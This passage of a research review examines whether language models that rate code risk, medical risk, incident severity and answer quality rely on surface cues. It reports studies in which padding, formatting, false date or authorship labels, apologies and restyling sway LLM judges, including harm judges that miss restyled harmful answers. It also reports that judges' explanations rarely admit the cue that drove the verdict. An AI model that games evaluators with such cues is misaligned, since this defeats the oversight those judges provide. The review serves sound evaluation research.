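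*A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes using LLM-Based Prediction* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version based on Llama 3 70B. About two changes in a thousand cause an outage, and blocking the 10% it rates riskiest catches just over 40% of outages. Out of 10,000 changes, 1,000 would be blocked to stop about eight of 20 outages, so over 99% of the blocked changes would not have caused an outage. Developers can also see a warning about a "substantial line count" and a recommendation to make smaller changes. This is sensible advice for reducing the chance of an outage, but a developer could mistake it for a statement about how bad the outage would be.

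Nam and colleagues came closest to testing whether language models understand a change. They collected 3,164 defective and 10,268 clean changes, each confined to one function. The defective changes were ones that developers had later reversed because of a fault, and a manual check of 100 found 92 correctly labelled. The researchers then presented the changes in distorted form to two fine-tuned models, CodeBERT and Qwen2.5-7B. For example, they swapped the labels on added and deleted lines, so that a change adding a safety check appeared to remove it.

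F1 fell by at most 0.0126, and Nam and colleagues conclude that the models rely on "superficial cues". But before the relabelling, the models already scored close to the F1 of about 0.38 that labelling every change defective would give, with 0.395 for CodeBERT and 0.354 for Qwen. F1 can also stay stable when individual predictions change in opposite directions. The distortions left the total number of changed lines the same, so they would not have affected a model that relied on total size, and the experiment is compatible with that reliance but does not test for it.

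### Comparing changes of equal size

No published study appears to have compared a language model's ratings among changes of equal size. Companies could do this for defect risk with predictions they already have, by grouping changes by the number of added lines and calculating the AUC within each group. LApredict would score exactly 0.5 in a group where every change adds the same number of lines, so any language model score above that would come from something other than the number of added lines.

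The usual labels do not record damage, so ratings of damage need a different test. A researcher could ask a model to rate both the chance that a change has a defect and the damage a defect would cause. The researcher could then compare the ratings for the permission change with those for another one-line change that corrects the spelling of a log message. The damage rating should be much higher for the permission change.

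The researcher could then add the 2,000-line renaming to both changes. The chance of a defect might rise, but the worst damage from the permission change would stay the same. If the model rated that damage higher, it would probably be treating size as severity. A lower rating would be harder to interpret, since the model might have overlooked one important line among 2,001.

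## Incident reports and medical risk

In medicine, researchers have changed the facts of a case to see whether a model's judgement of risk changes with them. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning* (2026), by Hou, Liu and colleagues, describes a test of this kind built from prescribing rules. Under one rule, older adults should take a lower dose of the painkiller tramadol if their creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute. A model that merely associates tramadol with kidney trouble will be right about some patients and wrong about others.

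### Adding a warning and withdrawing it

Hou and colleagues took their rules from sources such as the Beers Criteria, a US list of drugs that are risky for older people. They checked each rule against its source by hand, then used scripts to turn the rules into 467 multiple-choice questions, which experts reviewed. Of these, 284 present a fixed patient. The other 183 change a fact that determines whether a rule applies, such as the patient's age or kidney function, and keep the other details the same where possible. The models answered each question separately and were not told which cases belonged together.

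In one question, a 73-year-old man with back pain has a creatinine clearance of 52, and the model has to choose which of four painkillers needs a lower dose because of his kidneys. Tramadol does not need a lower dose at 52, so the correct answer is "None of the above". If his clearance were 25, the answer would be tramadol. Lingshu-32B, a medical model, cited the value of 52 and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then wrote that tramadol can accumulate in patients with moderate kidney impairment, and chose tramadol.

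The 28 models averaged 63.6% on the fixed cases and 45.1% on the changed ones. On the changed cases, they were right 57.7% of the time when the changed fact made a warning necessary, but only 37.1% of the time when it removed the need for one. 25 of the 28 models did worse on the second kind.

In most of these failures, the models had noticed the changed fact. They mentioned it in 85.6% of their wrong answers on withdrawing a warning, and in 69.8% they still selected the same drugs as before. Bug bounty reports rarely rule out something worse, but these questions state the fact that makes the warning unnecessary.

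However, the question does not include the rule. A model that does not recall the threshold of 30 might give the more cautious answer because 52 is below normal. Adding the rule to the prompt would show whether the model lacked the knowledge or failed to apply it.

The answer format may also contribute, because withdrawing a warning often means choosing "None of the above". *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models did much worse on medical exam questions after researchers replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A fair comparison would include questions that have no familiar warning but where a "none" option is still correct.

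Three models did no worse at withdrawing warnings than at adding them. Two were weak at both, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the best of the 28. It scored 74.6% on adding warnings and 77.9% on withdrawing them. Those percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 71 and 53 out of 68, so the difference is too small to mean much. Still, models evidently don't have to be worse at withdrawing warnings. Gemini got both cases right in only 48.3% of linked pairs, however.

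Medical training raised accuracy on both kinds of question but did not close the gap between them. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma-3-27B, scored about 22 points higher than the original on each, reaching 76.1% on adding warnings and 32.4% on withdrawing them. Accuracy also varied with the type of fact, averaging 84.5% when the rule depended on pregnancy and 30.0% when it depended on another medical condition. Hou and colleagues observe that models do best when a single stated attribute points directly to a familiar warning. A model could answer such questions easily by applying the rules, or just by having learned which words go with which warnings.

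### Typing errors, tone and gender

The reverse test changes how a patient writes but keeps the medical facts the same. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, made nine such edits to cancer patients' questions and to posts from a medical forum on Reddit. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model whether the patient should manage at home, visit a clinician, or receive a resource such as a lab test. Models sometimes answer the same text differently on repeated runs, so the researchers measured this variation on the original text and subtracted it from the changes they found after the edits.

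The table shows results for managing at home, in percentage points above that baseline. The last column covers only patients who clinicians said needed more care.

| Edit | Answers changed | Changed to "manage at home" | Wrongly changed to "manage at home" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
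| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Average of all nine | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. In the paper it covers, that range describes changed answers in either direction, and the figure for changes towards managing at home is about 5 points.

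Extra spaces and capital letters cannot plausibly change a medical fact, so adding them should not change a model's answers, yet the models changed some of theirs. Colorful language changed about twice as many answers as spacing or capitals did, which suggests that its effect comes partly from tone and partly from a general instability in the models' answers. This comparison is rough because the colorful versions were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals. Yang and colleagues, who used paraphrases as a baseline on similar triage questions, also found a clear effect only for colorful language.

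Colorful language produced the largest increase in changes towards managing at home, although the models should have recommended more care if dramatic wording made a case seem more serious. But the study's measure of reduced care doesn't count changes towards more care, so it would also rise if answers only became less stable. Gourabathina and colleagues found no change in overall accuracy on these patient messages, so the edits must have corrected about as many errors as they caused. They say they aimed to show that answers change, not that an edit reliably shifts them in one direction.

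*Sense and Sensitivity*, a follow-up study, had five models and ten physicians judge cases in their original form and with edits to gender or tone. No physician saw two versions of the same case. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 84% to 86%. On cases edited to use colorful language, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9.

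An edit may accidentally change something medically relevant, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where most physicians gave the same answer before and after the edit. The table shows the average change in accuracy on those cases, in percentage points.

| | Manage at home | Visit a clinician | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
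| Llama-3.3-70B | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |

The stability of the physicians' answers in this table is almost guaranteed, because the researchers kept only the cases on which the majority view had not changed. The models' losses in accuracy are more informative. If an edit only changed borderline answers at random, it should correct about as many as it made wrong, but accuracy mostly fell.

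Across all cases, DeepSeek's accuracy on clinic visits fell from 82.8% to 59.6% when the patient's gender was swapped, and to 59.5% when it was removed. Such similar drops from two different edits suggest a shared cause, which may be GPT-4o's rewriting rather than gender or tone. GPT-4o rewrote all the edited texts but not the originals, so a GPT-4o rewrite that left gender and tone unchanged would have been a useful control.

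Gourabathina and colleagues also found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did, and that edits often increased this tendency. The measure used for the 2025 results could not detect a move towards more care, which may explain why the two sets of results seem to conflict. Together, the two studies are good evidence that irrelevant wording changes medical advice, but they do not establish that dramatic wording consistently makes a case seem more or less serious. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier.

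Some edits that look irrelevant add facts. The clinical study *Beyond Accuracy* (by Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, not the 2020 paper on invariance tests) put a sentence giving the patient's race and sex before each of 150 exam questions. The models changed their answers in 20.3% of comparisons. But the added sentence also gave an age, which was 45 by default even when the question was about a newborn. A changed answer in such a case could be a reasonable response to the contradiction.

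### Hospital incident reports

Hospital staff report events such as medication errors and falls, and usually rate their severity. In *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (2026), Chen, Islam and colleagues trained models to rank such reports so that specialists could read the most serious ones first. They used 101,239 reports from a Canadian health system. A committee of clinicians and safety specialists had assigned a severity level to 2,675 of them, including 1,037 rated high.

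The best model, a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, placed 83.0% of the high-severity events in its top 200. Ranking by the reporters' own severity ratings placed 41.0% in the top 200. The model was trained on the committee's past decisions, which gave it an advantage over reporters who may not have known the committee's standards. The committee saw only reports that specialists had passed on to it. Chen and colleagues treated all other reports in their full dataset as not severe, so a model that flagged a serious event the specialists had missed would be marked wrong.

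Unlike CVSS scores, these labels mostly describe harm that has occurred, so a report that the patient died provides much of the information needed to choose a label. But a very ill patient may die after an error that did not contribute to the death. A sensitivity test could keep the death in the report and change only whether the error contributed to it.

People also find it difficult to distinguish poor care from harm. *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England* compared reviewers' judgements of whether patients had suffered avoidable harm. General practitioners agreed with each other on 92.9% of 3,447 cases, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.12, because chance agreement is very high when nearly all cases get the same answer. On 335 cases, the practitioners agreed with the study team 69.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.37. They often proposed harm where the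 team saw poor care that had not led to harm. Poor care is a plausible proxy for harm, and a model trained on the practitioners' labels could learn to rely on it.

Suppose a nurse prepares ten times the prescribed dose of a drug. In one report, the patient receives it and stops breathing. In another, a colleague notices the mistake and throws the syringe away. The second event is a near miss under the Canadian hospitals' scheme, but the medication experiment suggests that a model that has trouble withdrawing warnings might still rate it as severe. Chen and colleagues did not test their model on pairs like this.

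The medical results are a reason to run such a test, but they can't show what the error rate would be. Hou and colleagues' questions have clear thresholds and one correct answer, whereas incident severity often involves judgement. Triage advice differs even more from a severity label, because it also depends on the downsides of an unnecessary visit. For example, a doctor may reasonably send a patient with a probably harmless lump for a scan.

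*PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on the related task of deciding whether invented incidents met Minnesota's criteria for the 29 kinds of serious event that hospitals must report. The models could ask for missing facts or answer "Uncertain". In 257 cases, the facts were complete but the policy didn't cover the incident or contradicted itself, so "Uncertain" was the correct answer.

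GPT-5.5 answered "Uncertain" in 66.5% of those cases and "Reportable" in 32.3%, which leaves about 1% for "Non-Reportable". GPT-5 answered "Uncertain" in 7.8% and "Reportable" in 72.4%. All 15 models leaned towards reporting when they made a definite choice, but the researchers generated the 257 cases from 11 templates, so this tendency may be specific to those situations. The task also has no severity levels, and a model could be too quick to report an event but still judge correctly how much harm it caused.

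### Incidents involving AI

Public databases collect news reports of harm caused by AI systems, and researchers have begun to use language models to sort the reports. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku read each record and decide whether it matched a precise question, such as how often chatbots encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The model also estimated how many instances of harm each record described.

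Three or four people checked a sample of records for each of two topics, chatbots and injuries from autonomous vehicles. On whether a record matched the question, the model agreed with a person more often than two people agreed with each other, after correcting for chance. The average kappa was 0.81 compared with 0.68 for chatbots, and 0.69 compared with 0.56 for autonomous vehicle injuries. The raters also recorded severity and the amount of harm, but the published agreement figures cover only the matching.

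The estimated amount of harm needs its own check, because a wrong estimate for one record that summarises many cases could outweigh every individual case in the database. For the chatbot question, the model estimated two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025, although the number of matching records rose only from two to twelve. Six of the twelve described individual people and three described safety tests, so most of the increase probably comes from the other three, which summarised many cases and included a statement by OpenAI about its users.

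*MHSafeEval* (2026) compares a model's severity scores with expert judgements. The model rated harmful responses by AI counsellors from 1 to 5, and two experts independently judged 100 of the dialogues. But the experts only marked each dialogue as harmful or not, and the researchers counted any score of 2 or more as "harmful". The comparison therefore cannot show whether the model was right to score a response 5 rather than 3.

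The model caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the dialogues that the experts considered harmful and agreed with them on 77.9% to 86.8% of all dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Those figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement on roughly two thirds to four fifths of the dialogues, because most were harmful. A model that labeled every dialogue harmful would have perfect recall.

### An audit of the labeller

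The software security organisation OWASP publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models, based mainly on expert votes. Lambros and Wilson, who help lead that project, wanted to compare the experts' votes with real incidents in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They had three language models sort 6,639 records into 20 risk categories by voting, and checked this labeller category by category.

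A human reviewer then labelled 1,200 of the records, first judging each one from its text alone, then making a final decision after seeing the models' votes. Judging the text first reduces the risk that the reviewer simply follows the models, but showing the votes before the final decision brings some of that risk back. Lambros and Wilson could measure the models' influence by reporting how often the reviewer switched to their answer.

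For two categories, including prompt injection (text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions), 93% of the models' labels were right. Only 13% were right for "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", which covers attacks on the numerical representations of text that many applications search. The models often put cases of corrupted training data there. For the category covering exposure of hidden instructions, 31% were right. Attackers often expose those instructions to write a better prompt injection, so many incidents plausibly fit both categories.

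A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences, but the audit still has gaps. All 323 separate checks of whether labels were right used records from software vulnerability databases, so none covered the 342 news-based records of harm. About 38% of the 1,200 records belonged in none of the 20 categories. It is unclear how well the classifier handled such records, because Lambros and Wilson state in one place that it never used the "out of scope" option and in another that the models' consensus put 2,394 records there.

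The audit tests what kind of incident a record describes, not how severe it was. It ranks kinds of incident by how often they occur, so a thousand minor leaks would outrank a single disastrous one. But a wrong category could lead to a wrong severity label if a model scores incidents by type, as CVSS-BERT could with cross-site scripting.

Auditors could check severity labels using the same procedure with a few changes. They would sample records from every level the model assigned, including Low, and hide the model's labels until the reviewers had made their final decisions. At least two reviewers would need to judge the same records, to show how much people agree. The auditors would also have to count a Critical incident labelled Low as a worse error than one labelled High.

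## Language models as judges of quality and harm

Developers often use one language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the output of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge's prompt contains a task, one or two answers, and grading instructions. The judge gives a single answer a score or a label such as "harmful", but if there are two answers, it picks the better one or declares a tie. Many judges also write a short reason.

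Judging an answer resembles labelling severity, since in both tasks the model reads a text and gives a verdict. Few researchers have reworded a severity report while keeping its facts, but many have run the equivalent test on LLM judges. They add padding, an apology or a false date to an answer and check whether the verdict changes. These experiments are the clearest evidence that surface cues can change a model's verdict, although most of the verdicts concern quality rather than severity.

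### Padded, shortened and formatted answers

A judge may choose a longer answer because it contains more information. To separate length from content in *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 50 questions and then expand each answer without adding facts. The original answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178, but an unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. Soumik also cut 25 good answers from about 485 words to about 182 to create pairs in which the longer answer was more complete.

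The length score in the table is the share of padded pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. The last column shows how often the judge chose the complete answer over the shortened one.

| Judge | Length score, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning, a rubric and both orders | Complete answer chosen, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
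| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Soumik concludes that the Llama and Gemini judges favour length, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o are more sensitive to quality and mark down filler. The evidence that some judges favour length is stronger than the evidence that others mark down filler. With 50 pairs, Llama's +0.44 is a net preference for length of 22 verdicts, which is unlikely to be chance. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of only six verdicts and GPT-4o's −0.04 is two, so either judge may have had no preference.

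The shortened answers don't explain why the judges differ, because a judge that picks the better answer and one that always picks the longer answer would both choose the complete version. The padded pairs are also imperfect. In 16 of the 50, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, and Soumik scored those pairs by actual length. Some judges may have preferred the padded answers for their extra explanation, and there was no human check that the two answers in each pair were equally good.

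The corrections did not remove the preference for length. Asking for step-by-step reasoning left Gemini 2.5 Pro's length-preference score unchanged and raised the scores of the other four judges. The most elaborate correction combined reasoning with a five-part scoring rubric and showed each pair in both orders, counting contradictory verdicts as a tie. It lowered one judge's score by the equivalent of four verdicts and raised the rest. Claude became more favourable to padding under this correction, even though its agreement with human preferences on a separate benchmark rose from 58.0% to 69.5%.

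Formatting had a larger effect than length. Soumik paired plain prose with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, lists and bold type. Four of the five judges preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76 on the same kind of scale, while GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. The preference was strongest for technical subjects, where headings and lists may help a reader, and weakest for creative writing. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude.

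Soumik ran these tests between April and June 2025. Later results on length depend heavily on the test. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it examined on the MT-Bench benchmark, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Even the highest value, from the older GPT-4o mini, was only 0.010, so better models probably don't explain the difference from Soumik's results.

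*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested judges as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across twelve tests of irrelevant cues, the median 2026 judge changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. None of the five 2026 judges showed a bias towards either position in a pair, although both older judges did. All five showed a length bias when the better answer was padded. Since a judge usually prefers the better answer before padding is added, current judges may be penalising padding.

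### False labels on unchanged answers

Padding an answer changes its text, so it may also change its content. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, avoided this problem by leaving the answers unchanged and adding a false statement about each one's origin. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. One version of the prompt included a note dating the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, and the other version swapped the dates.

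GPT-4o chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer had the recent date and 42% of the time when it had the old one, a difference of 30 points, so at least 30 of the 100 verdicts changed with the dates. For stories, the difference was 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points on factual answers and 4 on stories. Both versions of the prompt contain the same answers and the same two notes, so this design needs a paraphrase baseline less than most rewording experiments do.

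Claims about authorship also had an effect. GPT-4o's preference for a factual answer rose by 18 points when a note attributed the answer to a human expert rather than an unknown source, and by 7 points when the note attributed it to a human without calling them an expert. With 100 pairs, the 7-point shift could be due to chance.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and more kinds of label. The table shows the results for stories. Each shift is the percentage-point change in how often the judge chose the first story when the labels were swapped. The last column gives the range of mention rates across the three kinds of label.

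| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated author | Explanations that mention the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 0–1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 | 0–3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 | 0–6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 | 0–13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 | 0–1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 | 0–5.5% |

The judges' explanations for their choice of story almost never mentioned the label. In the 2025 experiment, none did, and the explanations instead cited qualities such as clarity or completeness.

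Two judges mentioned the date more often on factual questions, Gemma in 46% of its explanations and Qwen in 57%, but their verdicts still shifted by 37 and 32 points. These rates cover all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label did not change, so they don't show how often the judges mentioned the date when the label did change the verdict.

A judge can also mention a label that has little or no effect on its verdicts. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, Gemma mentioned it in 25% of its explanations of factual answers and Qwen in 46%, but Gemma's verdicts shifted by 0 points and Qwen's by −3. Labels for the author's gender had no consistent effect on any judge, and no explanation mentioned them.

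A text's date or its author's expertise can be relevant to its quality. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that cannot check every claim might reasonably give more weight to an expert. The judges also had no way to detect that the labels were false. This defence is weaker for the stories, where a recent date is little evidence of quality, and it does not excuse judges for leaving the label out when they explained their judgments. The labels worked as surface proxies, much like the hospital token in the X-ray scans.

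### What changes inside a judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside a judge when such cues are present. They first measured how cues affect scores from 1 to 10. They took answers to 4,500 questions and made favourable and unfavourable versions of them using seven kinds of cue, including claims about authorship, claims about what other reviewers thought, and changes of tone. Four of the seven kinds left the answer itself unchanged.

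Unfavourable cues lowered the average score of all seven judges, from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, and those averages exclude two kinds of favourable cue that tended to lower scores. A claim that most reviewers disliked the answer had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, lowering its scores by 1.56 points. Unfavourable changes of tone, the cue most like alarming wording in a bug report, lowered them by only 0.07.

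Xu and colleagues then examined the internal states of three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. A language model represents its input as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of the prompt, once for the plain answer and once for the same answer with a cue. The difference between the two lists is the change the cue made to the model's internal state. Across many answers where a cue had clearly moved the score, these differences pointed in similar directions, and each kind of cue had its own typical direction.

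To test whether a direction affected the score, the researchers changed the judge's internal activations while it was scoring, using three kinds of unfavourable cue. Adding a cue's direction made the judge score a plain answer as if the cue were there. Subtracting the direction from an answer that did contain the cue brought the score back close to the original. Random changes of the same size had at most a tenth of the effect, so the result was not just a reaction to any disturbance. Using the direction for a different cue had an intermediate effect, which suggests that the cues share part of a mechanism.

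The internal directions also helped predict bad scores. On three benchmarks not used to find them, a simple predictor achieved an AUC of 0.82 in identifying answers that would lose at least one point, where guessing gives 0.5. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63.

This is stronger evidence than a judge's own explanation, because the researchers changed the judge's internal state along these directions and its scores changed. As Xu and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the judge normally relies on these directions alone. It also does not show what a direction represents. The direction for bad reviews might represent something like "other people distrust this answer", which a judge could have some reason to consider. The researchers looked for the directions in cases where the cue had worked, so the internal results don't show how often cues work.

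### Judges that rate harm

Some judges assess whether an answer is harmful, a task closer to severity labelling. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two answers was safer. When the answers were identical except that one included an apology, the correct verdict was a tie, because the apology removed nothing from the answer. Nine judges instead favoured the apologetic version, by 39 to 97 percentage points. Command R favoured the other answer by 49 points, and Command R Plus was nearly neutral.

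Tests with pairs of identical answers exaggerate the effect an apology has in practice, since the judge has nothing else to choose by. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant therefore also compared real answers from different models and added apologies to one model's answers. The apologies changed that model's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Length changed it by no more than 2 points, and false references to authoritative sources either had no effect or lowered it by up to 8 points. In the quality experiments, however, an "expert" label gave answers an advantage, so signs of authority can either help or hurt an answer.

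Rewriting harmful answers in a different style can also hide the harm from some judges. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to restyle 100 answers in three ways, which left human labels of the harm almost unchanged. With one style, the worst-affected judge missed 36% of the 50 harmful answers, up from 12%. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges tested, so rewriting does not always make judges less accurate, though a neutral paraphrase would have been a better control.

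*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports the most controlled test of harm judges, which added text around each reply but left the reply itself unchanged. For most of the eight judges, verdicts barely changed. In the two worst cases, added text that made a new claim turned 19.9% and 12.3% of a judge's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe" ones. Text that only changed the tone flipped about 2% of the same judges' correct verdicts. The verdicts of one purpose-built safety judge changed no more than they normally vary.

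The weakness depended partly on the instructions. With the same model, a shorter grading prompt that told the judge to ignore tone and look only for harmful content cut the figure from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt had also told the judge to grade content and not tone, so such a warning does not always work. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried a different remedy, a panel of three models chosen partly because they were biased in opposite directions. The panel was less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and the order of the answers still affected it.

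These cues mostly made harmful answers look safer. Other cues make harmless answers look harmful, and this error is the most relevant to inflated severity. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) includes replies that agree to a harmful request but contain nothing useful. One judge gave them an average harm score of 0.961 out of 1, although its instructions said to treat such replies as harmless. Agreement usually comes before harmful content, so it is a good proxy for harm in ordinary replies, but these replies had no harmful content.

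Automatic evaluators may also label a reply harmful because its topic sounds harmful. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them on 1,040 replies that one of the researchers had labelled. OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 replies from one model that the researcher had not counted as harmful. A search for refusal phrases identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier saw only the reply, and Wan and colleagues conclude that it flags refusals because they mention bombs. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the errors and did not test whether the classifier still flags the refusals when those words are removed.

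Length again seems to matter little. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found no sign that longer refusals receive safer scores. Among 998 refusals, longer ones tended to be scored as slightly more harmful (correlation 0.208). But 96.3% of the refusals received the safest possible score, which left very little variation to explain.

### From comparing answers to labelling severity

Most of the large effects come from judges that choose between two answers, where even a cue with a small influence can change the choice. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that irrelevant features flipped about 35% of these choices but only 9% of absolute scores. Severity labels are closer to absolute scores, so the 30-point date effect and the 97-point apology effect would probably be much smaller on a severity scale.

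For example, suppose a cue adds 0.3 points to every score a model gives. If two answers deserve 6.0 and 6.2, adding the cue to the weaker one reverses the choice. A vulnerability that deserves 6.0 would move to 6.3 and stay Medium. The Medium band has 30 possible scores, from 4.0 to 6.9, and only the top three would cross into High. If Medium vulnerabilities were spread evenly across the band, the cue would change one label in ten.

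Absolute labels, however, are vulnerable to cues that every item shares. The effects of a shared cue may cancel out when a judge compares two answers, but they don't cancel when it labels each report separately, so if every report in the queue sounds alarming, a tenth of the Medium reports in the example become High. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, similarly found that a judge's strictness clearly mattered when its scores were used as absolute grades, but could not show that strictness changed the ranking of judges.

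Models may also avoid the ends of a scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) reports that model raters pull clinical scores towards the middle, which matters most for patients at the extremes. A severity model that did the same would underrate Critical cases and overrate Low ones, whatever words the reports contained. In the bug tracker results, two models moved reports from both ends of the scale towards Minor, which closely resembles this pattern.

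Written definitions should help, since they specify which facts count. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, the judge with stated criteria agreed most closely with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.81. But its prompt also differed from the others in other ways, and one person supplied all the labels. The wording of the definitions can also change the labels. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) gave one judge 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of a model's answers that it called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Rewording alone, with the same structure and framing, changed the share by up to 20.1 percentage points.

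Even with good definitions, someone has to choose the cutoffs between levels. Wan and colleagues applied two thresholds to the same set of harm scores from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, and counting only 5s gave 1.3%. They also point out that evaluators confuse whether a reply does what the user asked with whether it could cause harm. A reply can follow a dangerous request and still be too absurd to hurt anyone. A similar difference, between what a bug report claims and what the flaw actually does, caused much of the trouble with bug bounty reports.

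The experiments with false labels would be easy to repeat on severity ratings. A researcher could take vulnerability reports that include a complete demonstration of the attack and add a note attributing each one to a leading security firm or to an anonymous beginner. The CVSS base score should stay the same, because it does not depend on who found the flaw. A false date would be an even cleaner test here than it was for factual answers, because the base score is meant to stay constant over time. Asking the model for all eight judgements would show which ones changed, and asking for its reasons would show whether it mentioned the note.
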